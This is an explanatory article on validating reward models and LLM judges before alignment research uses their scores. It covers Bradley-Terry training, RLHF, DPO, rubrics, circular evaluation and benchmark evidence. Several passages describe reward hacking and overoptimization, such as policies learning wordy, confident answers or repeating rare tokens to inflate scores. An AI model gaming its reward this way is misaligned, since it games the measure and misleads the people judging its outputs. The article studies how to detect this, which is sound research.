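# Verifying Reward Models Before Alignment Research Relies on Them

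## What a reward model is and how alignment research uses it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a number meant to predict how good people would judge the response to be. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies on these scores because nobody can write a program that defines a helpful or honest answer, or pay people to read every response a language model produces during training. Engineers therefore train the reward model on a limited set of human judgments, then use its scores in place of further human judgments.

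### From human choices to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a labeler has marked as better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

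Since people disagree this often, the standard method predicts a probability and not a verdict. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assigns every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the score, the formula becomes:

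P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a person would prefer A. A difference of 2.0 would give about 88%, and equal scores would give 50%.

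Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only differences between scores matter, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Training on pairs therefore does not set a common zero point across prompts. A score of 2.0 for an answer about cooking and 1.0 for an answer about tax law do not show that the first answer is better, and raw scores from two different reward models are not comparable either.

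To build the model, engineers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a small one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair they then compute a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Lowering the average loss over all pairs pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down, most strongly for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

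The usual check on a reward model is accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the response the labelers chose receives the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test for reward models, mostly requires picking the one correct response out of four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, so an accuracy figure means little unless one knows the format of the test. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, so a correct pair with a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gap of 5.

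### What researchers do with the scores

The language model that produces the responses is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the answer. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models this way, with N = 16.

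Engineers can also use the scores to select examples for further training, called fine-tuning. Lambert explains that in rejection sampling, the policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each of many prompts, the reward model ranks them, and engineers fine-tune the policy on the top-ranked responses. They can keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. The second option compares scores between prompts, but training on pairs doesn't determine how those scores compare. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses each, the second option keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another.

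Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model's scores to change the policy in small steps. The classic method has three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations of good answers, then collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model. Finally, the policy answers new prompts while an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the last stage. PPO trains an additional network, called the value model or critic, to estimate the expected reward, and it reinforces responses that do better than the estimate. It also limits the size of each update to keep training stable.

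*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which omits the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO computes the baseline from the group's scores. If three responses score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. The critic is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), so omitting it saves considerable memory and compute.

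Both algorithms normally work under a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two are identical. With the penalty, the quantity that training maximizes is, on average over the policy's responses:

score − β × (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

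In this expression, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their PPO runs, so a response 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model would lose 0.5 from its score. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

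The same authors proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the penalized objective above. For any reward r, the best possible policy under that objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives:

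r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which is too large to compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. The loss for preference pairs can therefore use the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores.

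A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model. Its score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before. Researchers can measure its accuracy as they would for any other reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that implicit reward models are generally less accurate than explicit ones. In one test in *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024), a DPO-trained version of the small open model Pythia-2.8B was 54% accurate, compared with 62% for an explicit reward model of the same name and size.

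### Judges, rubrics and verifiers

By 2026, many researchers were getting rewards from an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two, instead of from a network trained on human comparisons. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at less than a cent. He adds, as a rule of thumb, that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but share the judge's biases. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares.

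For mathematics and code, a verifier can often replace the judge. It compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the program against tests, and the reward depends only on whether the response passes. Training on such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Related learned models include outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution ends in the right answer, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between preference-based reward models, which apply broadly but need preference labels and can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but exist only where a machine can check the outcome.

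Rubrics fall between these methods. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge decides whether the response meets each of them. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten items range from a hard rule that the response names exactly five artifacts to a looser principle that the language should stimulate curiosity. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), each criterion counts as 1 if met and 0 if not, and the score is the weighted average. A response that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the grader. Some developers combine all of these methods, using code to check the formal requirements and a judge for the rest.

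### Training signal and measuring instrument

Alignment research uses a reward model's score in two ways, however the score is produced. The score can serve as a training signal that determines what the policy learns or which of its responses are kept. It can also serve as a measurement that researchers report, for example when they write that a new method raised the average score by some amount over an old one. Liu and colleagues distinguish these two uses and claim that most papers don't check the reward model for either.

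A single study may use a reward model both to train a model and to choose between models. The InstructGPT team trained its policy on the reward model's scores and also used those scores to select among fine-tuned models and to choose which version of a baseline to compare against. For the main result, however, the team asked human labelers which outputs they preferred.

The same defect in a reward model causes different problems in training and evaluation. For example, if a reward model gives extra credit for length, training against it produces a policy that writes long answers. Using it to compare methods leaves the policy unchanged but gives the best score to whichever method writes more. If the same reward model is used for both, the policy learns to write long answers and the evaluation counts the length as progress, so the reported numbers would not reveal the defect.

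A reward model that starts out accurate can fail in the same way because of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The score is a proxy for what people care about, and optimization finds responses where the proxy is high, including those where it is high by mistake. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that happens to earn a top score from the reward model. In a test on ordinary pairs, the flaw would appear in about 0.2% of cases and barely lower the measured accuracy. Best-of-4 sampling would encounter it on 0.4% of prompts, but best-of-1,000 would encounter it on 63% and select the flawed response whenever it appeared. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it changes the policy so that such responses become common. Lambert mentions policies that learned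 to give wordy, confident answers that were no more useful, or to repeat rare tokens that happened to raise the score. Researchers call this overoptimization, and experiments have shown true quality leveling off or falling while the score keeps rising.

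## Deciding what the reward model will be relied on for

A reward model can be ideal for one job and nearly useless for another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this for a reward model with perfect accuracy in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Such a model is optimal for best-of-N sampling, because only the order of the scores matters there. But if it gives almost equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write, reinforcement learning gets little signal from it, and the policy can take arbitrarily long to improve.

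Razin and colleagues also observed this effect in practice, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as their stand-in for human judgment. They made a copy that was perfectly accurate because it kept ArmoRM's ordering, but its scores lay closer together. A small language model improved more slowly when trained with this copy than with less accurate reward models, each of which correctly ranked at most 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. Over longer training, the less accurate reward models lost their advantage, as true quality leveled off sooner with them and could even fall.

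### What each use requires

When a researcher uses a reward model to select among samples (best-of-N), the serious error is scoring a bad response above every good one for the same prompt. The order of the remaining responses and the size of the score gaps don't matter. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the ground truth for judging the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the eventual result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. For best-of-N, the most informative test pairs combined a middling response with a worse one. For PPO, they combined a top response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further toward high scores.

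Training a policy puts more of the scores to work, and the responses keep changing. *Off-policy* responses are those that some other policy wrote, and a reward model soon meets the reverse problem: as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it learns from the responses of the starting policy but has to score a policy that moves ever further away. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors do damage along the way. In the simplest case they analyze, training pushes each response up or down by:

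probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

A bad response that outscores the best one can ruin training through reward hacking, because the policy may converge on it. A bad response with a merely above-average score can also stall progress for a long time if the policy already produces it often. Errors on responses that score below average are usually harmless, since the policy is moving away from those responses. Some errors help. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre but more probable one 0.8, and all others −1. The policy stagnated on the mediocre response. When the researchers wrongly scored that response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

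Ordinary accuracy gives all these errors equal weight. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and found that the correlation between accuracy and how much the language models improved was below 0.4, and in some settings negative. Adjusting the measure to discount harmless errors usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

Researchers also use reward models to score final results. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, compared alignment methods by the scores of publicly available "golden reward models", with GPT-4 as a second judge. This use requires accurate averages over many responses, and the most damaging errors are those that favor a particular method. Suppose people prefer method A's answer to method B's on 60% of prompts. A reward model that agrees with people on 70% of pairs, and errs equally often whichever answer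 they prefer, would give A a win rate of 54%. Over 1,000 prompts, that would very probably be enough to identify the right winner. A second reward model might agree with people on 80% of pairs but make all its errors on pairs where people preferred A, perhaps because it favors longer answers and B's are longer. It would give A a win rate of only 40%, so B would wrongly appear to be the better method.

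Researchers in the older field of evaluation metrics, the automatic measures used to grade translations and summaries, have names for this difference. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, explains that segment-level performance concerns individual pairs of outputs, while system-level performance concerns how whole systems are ranked. A metric can do well at one and poorly at the other, so Gehrmann recommends a test that matches the use. Metrics researchers also have experience with ties and with calibration, which is whether a score's size means what it should. Few reward modeling papers draw on this work. Citations between the two fields make up less than 10% of the total.

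Specifying what the reward model will be used for can also reveal a better tool for the job. Gehrmann tested a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters on the hard translation pairs of a reward model benchmark. From English into Chinese, it picked the translation that people preferred 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but from Chinese into English it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

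Finally, a reward model can serve as the gold standard in a simulated study. Researchers treat its scores as true quality and measure how they change when a policy is optimized against a different reward model. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM this way, explaining that human evaluation is expensive, and Shang and colleagues used it this way too. The gold standard is right by definition within the study, so the value of the results depends on whether it differs from the tested reward models in roughly the way that people do. If it shares a flaw with them, a policy that exploits the flaw raises both scores, and the overoptimization doesn't show up in the results.

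The choice of gold standard can change the finding. When Wen and colleagues used a gold standard trained on unflipped labels, true quality hardly fell under heavier best-of-N selection. When they used one trained on 15% flipped labels, true quality fell for nearly every reward model they tested. One safeguard is to repeat the study with another gold standard. Both ArmoRM studies did this and saw similar trends.

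### Training and scoring with related models

*MedAD-R1* (2026), which trains a model to find abnormalities in medical images, uses the term "circular evaluation" for scoring a policy with the reward model that trained it. Part of the reported gain may only show that the policy has learned to score well on that reward model. The team therefore used MedGemma-4B for rewards and a panel of three models from other families to measure whether the policy's reasoning supported its conclusion.

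Checking one reward model against another is still circular if the two are closely related, because models that share a base model or preference data are likely to share errors. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, used Qwen-family models as both the policy and the training judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 as the evaluation judge. The team still worried that training had rewarded Qwen-like phrasing instead of good care, so it had both the training judge and an unrelated model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score the finished policy and measured how well the two judges' scores agreed.

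For training, however, a shared lineage can be an advantage. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results can degrade significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages. Shared lineage can therefore be a reason to choose a reward model for training and to avoid it for scoring, so a project that does both will usually need two models. *EnGRICH* (2026) kept the two roles separate. It compared four ways of building a reward model by training a policy against each, with the same starting model and settings, and scored the policies with evaluators independent of all four.

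Even models from different companies may not be independent judges. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to the articles they came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, though all the prompted models were only 70% to 74% accurate against human labels. Two judges with 72% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 60% of such yes-or-no questions. Mistakes in the human labels may explain part of the extra agreement, but Gehrmann infers that the models look for similar features.

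### Writing down a claim and a pass mark

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A research group has two methods, A and B, for training a chat model and wants to know which produces answers that people prefer on general chat prompts. It plans 12 versions of the experiment, with different random seeds and amounts of training data. Human judgments for all 12 would cost too much, so the group hopes to use an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters. Before downloading one, it writes down a reliance claim, a statement of what has to be true of the reward model for the conclusion to hold:

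> In each version, the policies trained with A and B answer the same 1,000 general chat prompts. If the reward model scores one method's answer higher on at least 60% of the prompts, people would prefer that method's answers overall. Neither method used this reward model or a closely related one in training.

Because the claim is narrow, the group needs no evidence about mathematics or about how well the reward model trains a policy. The group compares answers only within a prompt, so it doesn't matter that the scores lack a common zero point across prompts. The claim also implies that the right test material is pairs with one answer from each method.

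The group next sets a pass mark, the test result that the reward model must reach before the group relies on its scores. Researchers who have already seen 66% agreement and a favorable result for their own method can easily find reasons why 66% is enough. Setting the mark in advance removes that temptation, although the mark may still be a poor one.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) illustrates both points. This pre-registered study, whose plan was public before the data existed, measured how often language models invent sources. An LLM judge with web search classified most of the roughly 40,000 citations. The plan required the judge to match blind, hand-checked labels (real, fabricated or unverifiable) at least 90% of the time. On 50 citations, it matched 96% of the time. A simpler program that looked citations up in databases matched 46% of the time.

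But 88% of those 50 citations were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. The judge got four more citations right than that, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.125). Naboulsi therefore drew a second sample of 150 citations with a larger share of fabrications. On this sample the judge's accuracy was 72%, against 55% for always answering "real", and it caught 78% of the fabrications. The second sample came from different material and followed a stricter procedure, so the drop from 96% to 72% does not show that the judge got worse. A weakness of both checks is that Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels.

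The second sample also revealed a fault outside the judge. The study had accepted without review every citation that the database program marked as real, but only 12 of the 20 in the sample should have been accepted. Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 such citations. The study's main effect is how much more a request for citations increases fabrication in post-trained models than in base models. It grew from 33.5 to 47.8 percentage points after the re-examination.

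A percentage alone is therefore a poor pass mark. It needs a stated test sample and a trivial rival to beat. The invented group decides that three people will judge each of 400 pairs, drawn evenly from the 12 versions, and sets these conditions:

- The reward model agrees with the majority on at least 70% of the pairs.
- It beats the rule "choose the longer answer" by at least 5 points.
- Its agreement differs by no more than 10 points between pairs where people preferred A and pairs where they preferred B.

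The last condition guards against errors that favor one method. A 10-point imbalance in these errors could make a true tie look like a 55% win rate, so the claim requires 60%. Sampling error and label noise add to the uncertainty.

The group also decides now what it will do if the reward model fails any condition. It will drop the 12-way comparison, pay people to compare A and B in the two most important versions, and report only those results. It may try another reward model, but only on fresh pairs, because if it kept testing candidates on the same 400, one would eventually pass by chance.

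### Whether the check has to come first

Some projects, such as InstructGPT, have people judge the final policy. If people prefer the new policy, that result holds even if the reward model is flawed. But when training fails, as Wen and colleagues point out, researchers cannot tell from an evaluation of the final policy whether the reward model or the optimization caused the failure, and they have already paid for the training run. A paper that reports the failure of an alignment method needs to rule out a bad reward model as the cause.

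Another defense is that a shared reward model affects every arm of an experiment equally. Naboulsi answers that equal error shrinks the difference between arms, while unequal error can move it in either direction. If the error is equal, any difference that remains is, if anything, understated. But equal error may also hide a difference, so this defense doesn't support a paper's conclusion that two methods perform the same.

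Researchers can test whether the error is equal across the conditions they compare. Naboulsi's judge marked 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material had barely changed. One test showed no clear sign that this shift affected some prompt conditions more than others (p = 0.12). A second test, based on how much the judge had searched, did show a difference (p < 0.001), but Naboulsi trusts it less because the amount of searching depends partly on the citation. In training, equal error is doubtful if the arms use different language models. Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models and found that the best reward model varied with the language model.

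Checking also costs money. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human label, the invented group would pay at least $1,200 for three judgments on each of 400 pairs. That is far less than the $36,000 or more it would cost to have people judge all 12 versions in full. If the group had only one version and 400 prompts, it could answer its research question directly from the labels needed for the check, and it wouldn't need the reward model. A full check is also hard to justify when the reward model only filters training data and people judge the outcome. In that case, reading a few dozen of its choices may be enough.

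## Choosing a candidate from public benchmarks, and what the scores predict

Public benchmarks let a research group narrow down candidate reward models before it pays for its own labels. Each benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses with the better response already marked, and a reward model's score is usually its accuracy on that set. The meaning of a score depends largely on who or what decided which response is better, and on where the worse responses came from. Several teams have also tested experimentally whether high scores lead to good results in use.

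### RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched in 2024 with four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each item is a preference pair, and in some pairs the difference is subtle but checkable, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) count 2,985 prompts in *RewardBench* and note that many of the pairs come from existing tests of chat models.

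By 2025, RewardBench had become easy for the best reward models. Malik and colleagues found that these models scored 20 or more points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlated less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the older benchmark.

RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. A reward model that favors long or neatly formatted answers loses points, so the benchmark is most useful to someone worried about that weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, report a score of 87.1% for a language model they trained to give reasons before its verdict.

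*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of situations, with 37 scenarios that test helpfulness, 12 that test harmlessness, and more than 18,000 pairs in all. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 14 language models wrote the responses. GPT-4 listed the features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then graded every response on a five-point scale. In a sample of the pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. An RMB score therefore partly measures agreement with GPT-4, which may have helped GPT-4o, a closely related model, rank first overall.

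RMB also contains lists with one winner and several losers. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser, which is much harder than choosing within a pair. On the harmlessness scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly in 66% of the pairs but passed only 30% of the lists.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), without any labels from language models. Its human-preference set holds 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. In this set, 6,120 people voted on answers from 20 strong models. People often disagree about such answers, so even a perfect model of average taste would match well under 100% of the votes. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of LLM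 judges agreed with 68.6%.

PPE's correctness set avoids questions of taste by using 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses, and the test's own checker marked each as right or wrong. PPE excludes most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. Since all 32 responses come from the same model, the mistakes are ones that model really makes, and a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing the style of a stronger language model.

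Frick and colleagues also use the 32 responses to simulate best-of-N sampling, plotting how often the highest-scoring response is correct as N grows from 1 to 32. On the programming test, many reward models' curves turned downward, which is overoptimization on a small scale. Results also varied widely between subjects. InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged 60%, but it picked the correct response in 73% of mathematics pairs and only 44% of programming pairs, which is worse than guessing.

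### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues wanted RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original and independent of the tests that developers run on finished language models. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests. New prompts also reduce the risk of contamination, in which a reward model has already been trained on the test material.

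Every domain except Ties uses items with one right response among four, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The table's last column gives the best score in each domain among the top 21 models in the published ranking.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognize | Basis for the right answer | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.2% |
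| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Programs that test the rule, then manual checks | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | Majority vote among model answers, then manual checks | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | The right decision to refuse or comply | Rubrics for GPT-4o, then manual checks | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked | Wrong responses that answer an altered prompt | 98.4% |
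| Ties | 102 | Every one of several right answers, such as the colors of the rainbow | Answer lists that the team wrote and checked | 90.6% |

Ties has its own scoring rule. A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers. The spread matters because a reward model that strongly favors "red" over "green" as a color of the rainbow would needlessly teach a policy to give less varied answers.

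The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The small domains also add noise. If each prompt is treated as an independent trial, a leading model's margin of error is about 7 points for precise instruction following and about 2 points for the overall score, which is often more than the gap between neighbors in the ranking.

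Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, led the published ranking with 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% as an LLM judge, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Malik and colleagues published the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, but the ranking covers models from 2025 and earlier, so anyone choosing a reward model now should look up newer scores. The overall order may also not suit a given project. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the Skywork model in Math but 18 points lower in Focus.

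Some papers use the same test material in a different format. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split each four-response item of RewardBench 2 into three pairs and left out Ties. In that version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1%, and a version of GPT-5 had the highest score, 93.4%. Comparing these figures with the 84.1% above would wrongly suggest that the Skywork model had fallen far behind.

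### Accuracy and results in simulation

To find out whether accuracy predicts results, researchers need a measure of how much a flawed reward model costs its user. Wen and colleagues define this cost as policy regret:

regret = (best achievable true reward − the policy's true reward) / (best achievable true reward − worst achievable true reward)

"Achievable" here means achievable by a policy at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Regret is 0 for the best such policy and 1 for the worst. Nobody can compute the best achievable policy for a real language model, so the team used an approximation called the normalised drop ratio:

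ratio = (J(π_proxy) − J(π_0)) / (J(π_gold) − J(π_0))

J is a policy's average true reward. π_0 is the starting policy, π_proxy is the policy optimized against the reward model under test, and π_gold is the policy optimized against the gold standard with identical settings. If J is 2.0 for π_0, 5.0 for π_gold and 4.1 for π_proxy, the ratio is 2.1/3.0, or 0.7, so the tested reward model delivered 70% of the gain from the gold standard. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means that the tested reward model did as well as the gold standard, and a negative ratio means that optimizing against it made the policy worse.

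The correlations with accuracy given earlier, 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, use this ratio to measure results. They are Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, over 90 pairings of a tested reward model with a gold standard. But someone who simply picks the highest-scoring reward model needs to know how often that choice is the best one. Wen and colleagues ranked the policy from the most accurate reward model among its rivals and scored it 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the most accurate reward model always produced the best policy.

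This experiment's conditions favored accuracy as a predictor. All ten reward models started from the same language model and differed only in the share of wrong labels in their training data, and the accuracy test used the same prompts as the optimization. As GPT-4o reworded a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results steadily weakened. Accuracy on a single subject also predicted results on that subject poorly. For mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 under best-of-N but only 0.15 under PPO.

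Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. But people need more comparisons to rank five responses than to rank two. Under a fixed labeling budget, the benefit shrank quickly for best-of-N and was not significant for PPO. Taking all the test responses from the language model to be optimized did not consistently help.

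Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict in the simplest case, where a score is the true quality plus independent random noise and both follow a normal distribution. Let d be the share of any gain in score that is a real gain in quality. It equals the variance of the true quality divided by the variance of the score. Their formula linking accuracy to d is equivalent to:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

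An accuracy of 75% corresponds to d = 0.5, so half of any increase in score would be real. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to d of about 0.9. If errors were always random noise, accuracy would fully predict overoptimization. In the experiments, however, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes behaved very differently as selection became heavier. Real errors can follow patterns that optimization exploits, and accuracy measures only how often errors occur.

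### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

The simulation used a reward model in place of human judges, but Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to prepare training data for the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the reward model's highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a random place in its ranking as the rejected one. They then trained one policy on each dataset with DPO. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies with one another and with unaltered models, without knowing which was which.

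The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216 against 1178 for the unaltered language model. That gap corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the unaltered model, though the margins of error overlap. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the group. A high RewardBench score did not guarantee a visible benefit from training.

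Frick and colleagues then looked for benchmark metrics that predicted these results. Accuracy on PPE's human-preference set was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Judging each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to as much as 0.80. The team suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

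With only nine policies, these conclusions are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many metrics and domains on the same nine results, which makes the best of them look better than it would on new results. All nine reward models scored high on RewardBench, so the negative correlation suggests that differences among high scores carried no useful information by 2024, but not that a low score is a good sign.

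Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) base a claim on an even smaller sample in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants, and the best model they tested reached 76% in its best domain. They call accuracy on the benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. But across six reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. They defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy figure rests on roughly 1,000 pairs. This makes each figure precise, but correlations of this size among six models could easily be due to chance.

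### Selecting responses and training a policy

Malik and colleagues had far more data for best-of-N because they compared 113 reward models. The prompts came from seven tests, and the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote the responses. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it picked was 0.87. Scores in the Math domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. Zhou and colleagues also report that RMB scores correlate positively with best-of-N results, and more strongly than RewardBench scores do.

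The 0.87 correlation has limits, however. Most of the seven tests have checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about open-ended writing. The team also chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many responses right that choosing among their responses hardly mattered. Finally, the reward models ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among a few close competitors.

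The same team also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table groups the results by each reward model's training data and the language model it was trained from. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the tests used after PPO. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tests, so its scores can be compared only with one another.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
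|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu line, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately weak ones from the Tulu line | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu line, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark correctly identified the weak reward models. Among the nine in the first row, however, a higher score did not lead to a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

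The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, yet PPO with them raised the policy's average by at most 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine in the first row. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The same three also scored highest on RewardBench, so its scores would not have predicted the problem either.

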